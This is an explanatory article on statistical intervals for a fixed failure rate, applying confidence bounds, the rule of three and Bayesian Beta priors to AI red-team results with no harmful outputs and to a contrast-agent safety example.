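# Credible and confidence intervals for the failure rate of a trained model

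## What a model's fixed failure rate is, and two ways to put an interval on it

Confidence intervals and credible intervals are ranges that statisticians put around an estimate to show how far it may lie from the true value. Both are usually reported at 95%, and the same data often give similar intervals, but the 95% means something different in each. Confidence intervals come from frequentist statistics, where a probability is a long-run frequency. Credible intervals come from Bayesian statistics, where a probability can also measure how strongly a person believes something.

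The failure rate of a trained AI model, written p, is the probability that the model fails on a task drawn at random from a stated range of tasks. A company that wants to use a language model in a bank or a clinic would like to know p before release. Testers can't read p off the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so they run the model on some tasks and infer p from the number of failures. A good model may fail only once or not at all, and then the choice of interval and the assumptions behind it can matter a great deal.

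### What has to stay the same

A model's failure rate depends on the conditions of its use as well as on the model itself. Software engineers define reliability as the probability of failure-free operation over a specified period in a specified environment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to language models, replacing the period of time with a number of future tasks. The failure rate is then one minus the reliability over a single task. Even a small failure rate matters over long use. A model that fails once in a thousand tasks on average has only about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 independent tasks without a failure (0.999^1000).

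The "environment" in this definition includes the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the tasks that users give the system. For example, an invented customer-service model fails on 1% of refund requests, 4% of booking changes and 20% of billing complaints. If 70% of its tasks are refund requests, 25% are booking changes and 5% are billing complaints, its failure rate is 0.7 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.7%. If prices then go up and the proportions shift to 40%, 40% and 20%, the failure rate rises to 0.4 + 1.6 + 4.0 = 6%, although the model has not changed.

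The failure rate also depends on the sampling settings. A language model produces text piece by piece, drawing each piece according to probabilities it computes for every possible next piece. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is; at temperature zero the system takes the most probable piece. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with true-or-false questions. At temperature 1, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions between one third and one, so it fails one third of the time on average. At temperature zero, it correctly answers every question where that chance was above one half. Those are three quarters of the questions, so the failure rate drops to one quarter even though the weights haven't changed.

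A model's harness, the program that feeds it inputs, runs its tool calls and manages its memory, can have a very large effect on its performance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for one model on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, both at the "max" level of reasoning effort. The model scored 62.7% with a plain harness that let it keep only its own notes, and 98.6% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. With the plain harness, lowering the effort setting from "max" to "low" reduced the score from 62.7% to 17.5%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that two changes to how the harness handled memory raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. These scores measure how efficiently a model plays compared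 with people, so they are not success rates, and one cannot subtract them from 100% to get p. Still, they suggest that any pass-or-fail rate would very likely change with such settings too.

When a model writes and runs programs, even the computing resources it is given can affect its success rate. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one model with one harness on one set of coding tasks and varied only those resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no memory or processor limits than with the strictest limits. Part of the reason is that the system killed some runs under strict limits for brief spikes in memory use. But generous limits also let the model install large software packages and solve tasks it could not solve before, so the test measured a somewhat different ability.

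In traditional software, a failure is a departure from the specification, but a language model has no such document, so someone has to define failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore treat reliability as conditional on a chosen definition of failure and a chosen scoring process, rather than as a property of the model alone. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example. In a test about booking a flight, the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the attempt was scored as a failure. A different scoring rule would have given the same behaviour a different failure rate p. The scorer may itself be a language model with some randomness. As long as the testers keep the scorer constant, p is still well defined as the probability that the scorer records a failure. An interval around p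 cannot show whether the scorer is right.

Retraining a model changes its weights, so the new version has its own failure rate. On the puzzle games, OpenAI reports a rate of 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for the later GPT-5.6 Sol. Trials of an old version can still inform a judgement about its successor, but only with an argument for why the two should be alike. Without one, the old trials can't be added to the new ones as if they came from the same model.

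### Why random outputs still leave one rate

A model's failure rate, p, can be fixed even if the model answers the same question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, just as a bent coin has a fixed chance of landing heads although its tosses vary. For a given model and set-up, each task has its own failure probability, perhaps 10% for one task and 50% for another, and p is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often each task comes up in the operational profile. The probabilities and weights are constant while the conditions are constant, so p is too. If the model's outputs have no randomness, each task's failure probability is zero or one, and p is the share of the profile on which the model fails.

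*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the randomness in a test score into data noise, which comes from the random draw of tasks, and prediction noise, which comes from variation in the model's outputs on those tasks. Data noise remains even when a model has no prediction noise. If such a model is right on half of all possible questions and a tester draws 100 of them at random, the number of right answers has a standard deviation of 5 across draws. Rerunning the test on the same 100 questions would not reveal this variation, because the score would be the same each time.

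Repeating the same tasks isolates prediction noise. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs by three models on a well-known set of programming tasks. The score from a single pass through the tasks varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the pass. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, which should in principle remove the randomness.

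The two noises add up. In symbols, let q be the failure probability of a randomly drawn task, so that p is the average of q. The variance of one scored attempt is then

Var(q) + average of q(1 − q) = p(1 − p),

where Var(q) is the data part and the other term on the left is the prediction part. If q is spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in another of Miller's examples, the two parts are 1/12 and 1/6, and together they make 1/4, which is p(1 − p) for p = 1/2. The split between them can differ a great deal at the same average. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the American standards agency, compares two groups of test questions on which a set of models scored about 83% on average. On word problems about small tables, the models were more consistent on each single question but differed more between questions than they did on problems about logical validity.

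If a tester draws a new task for every attempt and runs it once, the split between prediction noise and data noise doesn't matter. Each attempt fails with probability p, whatever the mixture of easy and hard tasks. This simplification no longer holds if testers run each task several times and pool the answers, because answers to the same question tend to fail together. Repeats reduce the prediction noise but not the data noise.

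They also need to decide which quantity they want to estimate. NIST separates accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. Someone who cares only about a published list of questions can ignore data noise. A decision to release a model concerns tasks that no one has yet seen, so p has to refer to the wider population, and specifically to the operational profile. Practice is weakest here, because benchmark authors seldom draw their questions at random from what users will ask, and Miller acknowledges that his own "super-population" of questions is hypothetical. An interval accounts for random variation in drawing the test questions from whatever population they came from. If users' questions come from a different population, the interval may be valid but for the wrong failure rate.

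### From the rate to the count

Let a trial be one scored attempt by the model, n the number of trials and x the number of failures. If each trial fails with the same probability p, and the result of one trial has no bearing on the result of another, then

P(x failures) = C(n, x) p^x (1 − p)^(n − x).

This is the binomial model. The factor p^x (1 − p)^(n − x) is the probability of any particular sequence with x failures and n − x successes, and C(n, x) is the number of orders in which they can occur. For a model with a true failure rate of 2% and a test of 50 trials, the formula gives a probability of 36.4% for no failures, 37.2% for one, 18.6% for two and 7.8% for three or more.

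Both assumptions can fail. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues defend independence for tasks that each start in a fresh session, but say it does not hold for systems that carry memory or the effects of tool use from one task to the next. Groups of related questions also violate independence, which affects how well intervals perform in small language-model tests. The failure rate may not be constant either. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because traffic slowed the model's responses, though they had not measured this formally. If the effect is real, a test run entirely at night estimates only the nighttime failure rate.

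### The confidence interval

An interval method assigns a range of failure rates to each possible count of failures. The model's true failure rate is an unknown constant, but before the test the range is random because it depends on the count. The method's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which its range contains the true rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method whose coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate is.

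Suppose that, in the 50-trial test, a method's ranges contain 2% when the count is zero, one or two, and miss it when the count is higher. If the true rate is 2%, the method succeeds with probability 36.4 + 37.2 + 18.6 = 92.2%, which is below the required 95%. Widening the range for a count of three to include 2% raises the coverage at that rate to 98.2%. No count lies between two and three, so the coverage cannot be exactly 95% here, which is why the definition uses "at least". The true rate is unknown, so one has to repeat the check for every other possible rate. Many common methods meet the requirement only approximately.

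Calculating a confidence interval doesn't require an opinion about which failure rates are plausible. This is its appeal, though critics also see it as a limitation.

### The credible interval

A Bayesian assessor expresses such an opinion as a probability distribution over the possible values of p, called the prior. After the test, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of each value of p by the binomial probability of the observed count at that value, then rescales the products to sum to one. The resulting distribution is the posterior, and a 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of its probability. Many ranges meet this condition, and a common choice leaves 2.5% on either side.

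As a simple example, suppose an assessor's prior allows only two failure rates for a model, 1% and 5%, and gives them equal probability. The model then fails once in 50 trials. That result has probability 30.6% if the rate is 1% and 20.2% if it is 5%, so the posterior probability of the 1% rate is 30.6 / (30.6 + 20.2), or about 60%. A colleague whose prior favoured the 1% rate by nine to one would give it a posterior probability of about 93% after the same test.

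Both assessors think the model has one fixed failure rate, which they do not know, and the 60% and the 93% describe their uncertainty about it. This uncertainty is easy to confuse with the spread of q from task to task. That spread exists because some tasks are harder than others, and it would exist even if no one were assessing the model. A prior for p may have the same shape, but it would narrow to a single point if the assessor learned the true rate.

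### What each 95% is a probability of

Suppose a model fails on 4 of 200 tasks, and a frequentist and a Bayesian each compute a 95% interval for its failure rate. By coincidence, the two intervals have the same endpoints. The frequentist's 95% means that if testers repeatedly drew 200 fresh tasks and applied the same method each time, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the model's rate. The Bayesian's 95% is the probability that this model's rate lies between those two endpoints, given the prior and the four failures. If the Bayesian then learns something else relevant, such as that a close predecessor failed far more often, the probability for that range will generally change. The frequentist's 95% will stay the same because it is a property of the method, fixed before anyone ran a task.

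*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that people very often give a confidence interval the Bayesian reading. This is understandable, because someone deciding about one model wants a statement about that model, and statisticians still dispute how far the frequentist's 95% can provide one once the failures have been counted.

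## No harmful output in 520 prompts: the confidence bound and the rule of three

Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave on purpose, usually by giving it prompts that ask for something harmful. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited public sets of such prompts, contains 520. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out what testers could claim about a hypothetical model that produced no harmful output on 520 prompts. The response to each prompt is a trial and a harmful output is a failure, so n = 520 and x = 0. Such a model could still fail sometimes, and testers would want to know how high its failure rate could be.

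### Why the textbook formula breaks down

The textbook confidence interval, which Brown, Cai and DasGupta describe as almost universally accepted, starts from the observed failure rate p̂ = x/n and extends 1.96 standard errors to either side:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

With no failures, p̂ and the standard error are both zero, so the textbook interval runs from 0% to 0%, whether the test used five prompts or five thousand. The formula uses the observed rate to estimate how much results vary from one test to the next, and an observed rate of zero implies no variation. But a model with a low failure rate will often have no failures in a test by luck. A model that fails on 0.3% of prompts would have none in 520 prompts about 21% of the time, and each time the interval would exclude the true rate.

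### From (1 − p)^n to 3/n

Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method needs no standard error. It tests every possible failure rate p against the observed number of failures and keeps the rates that the test does not reject. For a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound, the test rejects a rate if the probability of the observed count or a lower one is below 5% at that rate. When the observed count is zero, no lower count is possible, so the relevant probability is that of all n prompts passing. Each prompt passes with probability 1 − p, so if the trials are independent, all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n.

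For 520 prompts, this probability is 0.5% at a failure rate of 1%, so the test rejects 1%. At a failure rate of 0.5% it is 7.4%, so the test keeps 0.5%. The probability falls steadily as the failure rate rises, and the upper confidence bound U is the rate at which it equals exactly 5%:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05

1 − U = 0.05^(1/n)

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With n = 520, the upper bound U is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 prompts. With 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest test set that Kaur reviewed, the bound is 0.14%, or about one in 701.

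The method also gives a bound for every other failure count. For example, one failure in 520 prompts would give an upper confidence bound of 0.91%. If a model's true failure rate is 0.7%, the bound falls below it only when the run has no failures. This happens 2.6% of the time, within the 5% that a 95% bound allows. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same bound for false alarms by a tool that detects AI-written text, and notes that it is not a posterior probability for the rate. The bound also does not imply that the next test will have no failures.

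The approximation comes from taking logarithms of the first equation:

n × ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996.

When U is small, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so nU is about 2.996 and U is about 3/n. This approximation is the rule of three. For 520 prompts it gives 0.577%, against an exact value of 0.574%. The rule always overestimates U, because U is smaller than −ln(1 − U) and because the rule rounds 2.996 up to 3. The error is larger in small tests. With 20 trials the rule gives 15% and the exact formula 13.9%; with 10 trials they give 30% and 25.9%. With two trials the rule gives 150%, which is impossible for a failure rate.

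Doubling the number of harmless trials roughly halves the bound. A standard error shrinks more slowly, with the square root of the number of trials, so testers need four times as many trials to halve it. But the rule of three applies only while no trial has produced a harmful output.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, credit the rule to two papers. Louis published a note on confidence intervals after observing no successes in 1981, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand published a medical article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", in 1983. Their examples included a surgeon whose record was still perfect and an airline that had never had a fatality. The rule may be older. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, calls its origin unknown and dates its first discussion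 in the medical literature to 1975. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit is the only popular frequentist method that leads to the rule, although some priors give nearly the same number in a Bayesian analysis.

### One side or two

The bound of 0.57% comes from a one-sided interval, which allows a 5% chance that the bound falls below the true rate. A two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. With no harmful outputs, its lower end is zero and its upper end U solves (1 − U)^n = 0.025. Since ln 0.025 is about −3.69, U is approximately 3.69/n. For 520 prompts, the exact upper end is 0.71%, nearly a quarter higher than the one-sided bound, although both are labeled "95%".

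Reporting the two-sided interval after most results but switching to the one-sided bound whenever the count is zero breaks the guarantee of 95% coverage. The switch is appealing because no failure rate can be below zero, so reserving 2.5% for the lower end may seem wasteful. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, used this rule from June 2004 until August 2007, when its developer dropped it because of the coverage problem.

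Switching from a two-sided 95% interval to a one-sided bound after a run with no failures can reduce the coverage below 95%. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 0.65% and testers run 520 prompts. They see no failures 3.4% of the time, and the interval then stops at 0.57% and misses the true rate. They see eight or more failures another 2.2% of the time, and the lower end of the two-sided interval is then above 0.65%. Together these errors reduce the coverage to 94.4%. Without the switch, a run with no failures would give an interval up to 0.71%, which contains 0.65%, and the coverage would be 97.8%. Testers therefore have to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided interval before they see the count. For a decision about release, the one-sided bound is the natural choice because the concern is whether the failure rate is too high.

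Some published papers confuse the one-sided and two-sided limits. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, a retrospective study of hospital patients, calls 3/n the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval and describes it as conservative. But 3/n is lower than the two-sided limit, so this label overstates the confidence in it. If a report gives only "a 95% upper limit", readers have to guess whether it is one-sided or two-sided.

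### How often a worse model passes

Suppose a company releases any model that completes a test without a failure. Kaur calls a clean run a "false certification" if the model's true failure rate is unacceptable. The probability of a clean run is again (1 − p)^n, but here we assume the failure rate p and calculate the chance of the result. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts has a 0.999^520, or 59.4%, chance of passing all 520. If 0.1% is too high, such a model would be falsely certified more often than not.

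The same equation gives the number of trials testers need. To keep the probability of false certification below 5% at a failure rate p, n must be greater than ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). That means 299 trials for a failure rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The table combines these sample sizes with probabilities from Kaur.

| True failure rate | Clean run in 250 trials | In 520 | In 2,100 | In 10,000 | Trials needed for under 5% |
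|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |

A model with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of passing the test. Calculating the probability that a model which has passed has this failure rate would also require a prior.

Testers can do this calculation before running anything. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, uses it to rule out a 5% chance per run of an event the paper calls a "recovery". The risk of seeing no recoveries at that rate was set at 1% instead of the usual 5%. This required 90 independent runs, and 96 were registered. The paper also reports that if the true chance of a recovery were 1% per run, 96 runs would show none 38.1% of the time. Ruling out 1% at the same standard would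 take 459 runs.

### Two failure rates, one clean run

Safety reports often claim that a rate of harmful output has halved. Kaur compares how well two failure rates, 0.1% and 0.05%, predict a clean run. The probability of no failure in 520 prompts is 59.4% at the higher rate and 77.1% at the lower, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77 for the higher rate against the lower. A ratio of 1 would mean that the result was equally probable at both rates and gave no reason to prefer either. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to about 44% after the clean run.

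How much evidence 520 prompts with no harmful output provide depends on which failure rates one compares. This result is about 110 times less probable at a failure rate of 1% than at 0.1%, so it is strong evidence against a rate of 1%. It is very weak evidence that a developer has halved a rate of 0.1%. The one-sided confidence interval, which runs from zero to 0.57%, doesn't separate 0.1% from 0.05% either, because both lie well inside it.

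Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that has one failure, using the likelihood ratio of the higher failure rate to the lower. Between 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure gives a ratio of 1.54, which is somewhat stronger evidence for the higher rate than the clean run gives for the lower one. Between 1% and 0.5%, the clean run is the stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 0.07, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures in 520 prompts and seeing none would be surprising. For 520 prompts and a halved rate, the two results are equally informative when the higher rate is about 0.13%. Clean runs can therefore be useful evidence, though they don't help with very rare failures. To shift the odds tenfold towards the halved rate, a clean run would need 458 prompts if the higher rate were 1% and 4,602 if it were 0.1%.

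### The size of existing test sets

Kaur's audit of eight evaluation suites uses only the number of prompts or questions in each. It assumes failure rates rather than measuring them, so it covers what the suites could show, not how any model performed on them. Seven of the eight are large enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5% at a failure rate of 1%. At 0.1%, a suite would need 2,995 items, and the largest has 2,100.

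Comparing the failure rates of two models takes more prompts than bounding the failure rate of one. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, a test with AdvBench's 520 prompts would detect the difference only 22.6% of the time. A test with 2,100 prompts would detect it 59.3% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

The suites also measure different things, as Kaur acknowledges. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless, so a failure is a needless refusal. The 2,100 items come from a Chinese-language subset of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test. A model with no failures on them would have answered all 2,100 correctly, so the bound of 0.14% would apply to wrong answers about safety, not to harmful outputs.

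Even for AdvBench, the upper bound of 0.57% is probably too low, because it assumes independent trials. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will tend to refuse the others. Suppose the 520 prompts come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between responses within a family. A standard correction divides 520 by 1 + 9 × 0.1, which leaves an effective sample of about 274 and raises the upper confidence bound to roughly 1.1%. Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide, since the Clopper-Pearson formula requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a model in which the failure rate varies from family to family. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives a bound of about 0.8% with the same family size and correlation.

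The bound also covers only prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, and for harmful output it matters more whether the test prompts resemble what attackers send. AdvBench may still do so, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare it with.

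### Zeros in developers' reports

Calculating any of these bounds requires the number of trials and a count of failures in the same unit. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model produced a response that the scorer judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers can calculate an interval for the share of prompts that produced a flagged response (0.33% to 3.09%), but not for the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience. If a red-teamer sends a hundred messages and adjusts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial.

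Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, looked for zero or near-zero results in documents that eight AI developers published between January 2025 and August 2026. Three of the selected claims came with a count. They concern tests of capability, where the reassuring result is no successes instead of no failures:

- OpenAI reported that o3-mini had 0 successes in 10 attempts at one task involving AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures.
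- Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 0 of 4 reverse-engineering challenges. The scoring rule, Pass@30, counts a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds.
- Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 0 of 13 hacking challenges, with between 5 and 30 attempts at each, depending on its complexity.

With sample sizes of 10, 4 and 13, the exact formula would give one-sided upper confidence bounds of 26%, 53% and 21%, but these are bounds on different rates. OpenAI's ten attempts can at best bound the success rate on that one task. Anthropic's 53% would bound the share of similar challenges that the model can solve within 30 attempts, if the four challenges were a random sample of them. Counting attempts instead would give 120 without a success and a bound of 2.5%. That bound is too low, because attempts at the same challenge share its difficulty and are not independent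 trials of the model's ability across challenges. In Google's test, the number of attempts varies between challenges, so "solved" does not mean quite the same thing for each one.

Four other claims had no denominator. Microsoft reported a 0% rate of self-harm defects for Phi-4-Mini but gave neither the number of trials nor the exact number of failures. If the company rounded to the nearest whole percentage, two failures in 500 trials would also appear as 0%. Even if there were no failures, the upper confidence bound would be 26% for 10 trials and 0.03% for 10,000. Amazon, xAI and Meta made their claims in words. Meta, for example, said that Llama 4 enabled no plausible catastrophic risk. Singh searched 50 news posts and found no qualifying document from the eighth developer, Mistral.

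Singh's audit does not estimate how common these practices are. Singh took the earliest document from each developer that met the audit's criteria, and a developer that omits a denominator in one document may give it in another. Still, other reviews found similar gaps. Kaur took a preliminary look at nine documents from AI developers and found only one rate of harmful output reported with both an exact count and an exact denominator, and no result that described how dependent the trials were on one another. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 180 combinations of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outside evaluator had published results. On average, the outside evaluators filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to reproduce a test, and the developers filled in none.

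Kaur proposes a reporting template that would fix most of this. It includes the unit of a trial, the exact numbers of trials and failures in that unit, the number of responses per prompt, an estimate of the correlation between those responses, and the upper confidence bound. Developers should already have the data for most of these entries when they finish a test.

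## No reaction in 167 patients: the Bayesian posterior and its prior

Radiologists inject contrast agents to make blood vessels and organs easier to see on a scan. In a hypothetical case that Winkler and colleagues take from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, the standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 0.15% of patients. The first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had a serious reaction. Each patient is a trial and a serious reaction is a failure, so n = 167 and x = 0. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound is 3/167, or 1.8%.

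This bound is 12 times the old agent's risk, which doesn't help a radiologist who has to choose between the two. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of no reaction in 167 patients. Bringing the exact confidence bound down to 0.15% would take 1,996 patients without a reaction. The observed rate of zero is not a believable estimate. But the radiologist also knows that the new agent does the same job as one with a long record, and a Bayesian analysis can put that knowledge into the prior.

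### Beta distributions and how trials update them

The usual prior for a failure rate is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density at p is proportional to

p^(a − 1) (1 − p)^(b − 1).

The area under this curve between two rates is the probability that p lies between them, and the mean is a/(a + b). If a and b are both 1, the curve is flat and the prior is uniform. If a is below 1, the curve rises without limit as p approaches zero.

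Beta distributions are convenient because the binomial probability of x failures in n trials has the same form, p^x (1 − p)^(n − x), apart from a constant. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, so the exponents add:

p^(a + x − 1) (1 − p)^(b + n − x − 1).

This is the density of Beta(a + x, b + n − x), again up to a constant. The update adds the number of failures to a and the number of successes to b.

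Winkler and colleagues therefore treat a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior as equivalent to having already seen *a* reactions in *a* + *b* patients. The posterior mean, (*a* + *x*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*), is the reaction rate in the imaginary and real patients combined. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, points out that the size of the imaginary sample depends on which prior is taken to represent no data. An assessor who began with a uniform prior and then saw 3 reactions in 100 patients would hold Beta(4, 98), which for this assessor represents 100 patients, not 102. The two-patient difference hardly matters here, but when there are no reactions, even a fraction of an imaginary reaction can change the answer a great deal.

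### The uniform prior and the confidence bound

After n patients without a reaction, a uniform prior becomes Beta(1, n + 1), with density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The area to the right of a rate U is (1 − U)^(n + 1), so the 95% upper credible bound is the solution of

(1 − U)^(n + 1) = 0.05

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)).

For 167 patients the bound is 1.77%. Winkler and colleagues credit Jovanovic and Levy (1997) with the approximation 3/(n + 1), a Bayesian rule of three. Cook (2010) writes in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* that after a Bayesian derivation one can say "in clear conscience" that p is probably less than 3/n.

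The exact confidence bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is 1.78%. The two formulas differ by a single trial. Thulin (2013) explains in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is always a percentile of a Beta(x + 1, n − x) distribution. By the updating rule, this is the posterior from a Beta(1, 0) prior. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), has one more imaginary success, so the confidence bound after 167 patients equals the uniform-prior credible bound after 166.

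Few people would choose Beta(1, 0) to express their beliefs. Its density is proportional to 1/(1 − p), which rises so steeply near p = 1 that the total area is infinite, making the prior improper. As a belief, it would mean that the new agent almost certainly harms everyone who receives it. A frequentist justifies the bound by its coverage and doesn't need to hold this belief. The lower end of the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval corresponds to a different prior, Beta(0, 1), so no single Beta prior reproduces both ends.

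### How far the bounds differ

Besides the uniform prior, two other well-known priors are used to express ignorance. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is U-shaped, with its density highest near 0 and 1. The Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), is improper and is equivalent to adding no imaginary patients to the data.

Winkler and colleagues recommend an informative prior instead. They set its mean at the old agent's risk, 0.15%, and suppose the assessor is 95% sure that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%, five times the old one. Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits both judgements and is equivalent to observing 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. After the 167 real patients, the posterior is Beta(0.042, 194.96), with a mean of 0.022% and a 95% upper credible bound of 0.11%.

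The table gives the 95% upper credible bound after n trials without a failure, with the posterior mean in brackets. The bounds in the first row are also the exact confidence bounds.

| Prior | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 167 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 0) | 25.9% (9.1%) | 13.9% (4.8%) | 1.78% (0.60%) | 0.299% (0.100%) |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 23.8% (8.3%) | 13.3% (4.5%) | 1.77% (0.59%) | 0.299% (0.100%) |
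| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 17.1% (4.5%) | 9.0% (2.4%) | 1.14% (0.30%) | 0.192% (0.050%) |
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | none | none | none | none |
| Informative, Beta(0.042, 27.96) | 0.55% (0.11%) | 0.43% (0.09%) | 0.11% (0.022%) | 0.020% (0.004%) |

For large n, the Jeffreys bound is about 1.92/n, compared with 3/n for the uniform prior. The Haldane prior gives no bound because, with no failures, its posterior has infinite area near zero and is still improper. A proper prior close to it, such as Beta(0.001, 0.001), doesn't help, because a single patient without a reaction brings the 95% credible bound below one in a billion billion. Kerman regards such conclusions as a sign that a supposedly uninformative prior is far too informative.

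The posterior mean is also the probability that the next patient has a reaction. With the uniform prior it is 0.59%, four times the old agent's risk, and with the informative prior it is about a seventh of the old agent's risk. A radiologist may care most about whether the new agent is safer than the old one, which means a risk below 0.15%. After 167 patients, the probability of this is 22% with the uniform prior, 52% with the Jeffreys prior and 96% with the informative prior. With the informative prior, it was already 89% before the first patient.

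### Why the 167 patients cannot settle the choice

The likelihood is the probability of the observed result at each possible value of the risk p. For no reactions in 167 patients it is (1 − p)^167. Its highest value, 1, is at p = 0, and it falls to 0.98 at a risk of 0.01%, 0.85 at 0.1% and 0.19 at 1%. As with the 520 prompts, the result counts against a risk of 1% or more but hardly distinguishes 0.01% from 0.0001% or from zero.

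The probability of these very low risks therefore depends almost entirely on the prior. The uniform prior puts 0.01% of its probability on risks below 0.01%, the Jeffreys prior puts 0.64% there, and the informative prior puts about 80% there. The likelihood is nearly flat in this region, so it does not remove these differences. Kerman says that with no events, the likelihood provides no evidence that the rate differs from zero, and that all such evidence has to come from the prior.

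If no one has a reaction, adding patients lowers every bound but doesn't narrow the relative gap between them. At 1,000 patients, the Jeffreys bound is still 36% below the uniform one. With ten failures in a long series, the gap would be only about 4%. *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) makes a similar point with an example of 75 trials, in which the choice of prior is not a great concern if 40 are successes but needs great care if all 75 are. With 75 successes, the uniform prior gives a mean failure rate of 1.3% and the Jeffreys prior 0.7%. An assessor who picks a default prior before the trials can't know which case will arise.

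### For and against the uniform prior

The uniform prior is the oldest of these. Thomas Bayes argued for it in his 1763 paper, though *Reference prior for the binomial likelihood* reports that he seems to have had doubts, which may partly explain why he did not publish it himself. Its best-known recent defenders are Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen. Kerman reports that their 2008 paper, *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*, criticises priors in which a or b is below 1, and especially close to zero, because the information in the prior then affects the posterior too much. In their 2009 paper on the rule of three, Tuyl and colleagues add that, of the common uninformative priors, only the uniform prior and one proposed by Zellner agree with the rule. *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model* (Tuyl, 2017) extends the defence to trials with more than two possible outcomes,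 some of which have not occurred.

Agreement with the rule of three is a weak argument on its own, since the rule is a frequentist convention and a Bayesian needs some other reason to want the same number. The argument about small values of *a* seems stronger. A prior whose density is infinite at zero favours rates near zero, as the data already do, and an assessor who claims to know nothing has no obvious justification for using it.

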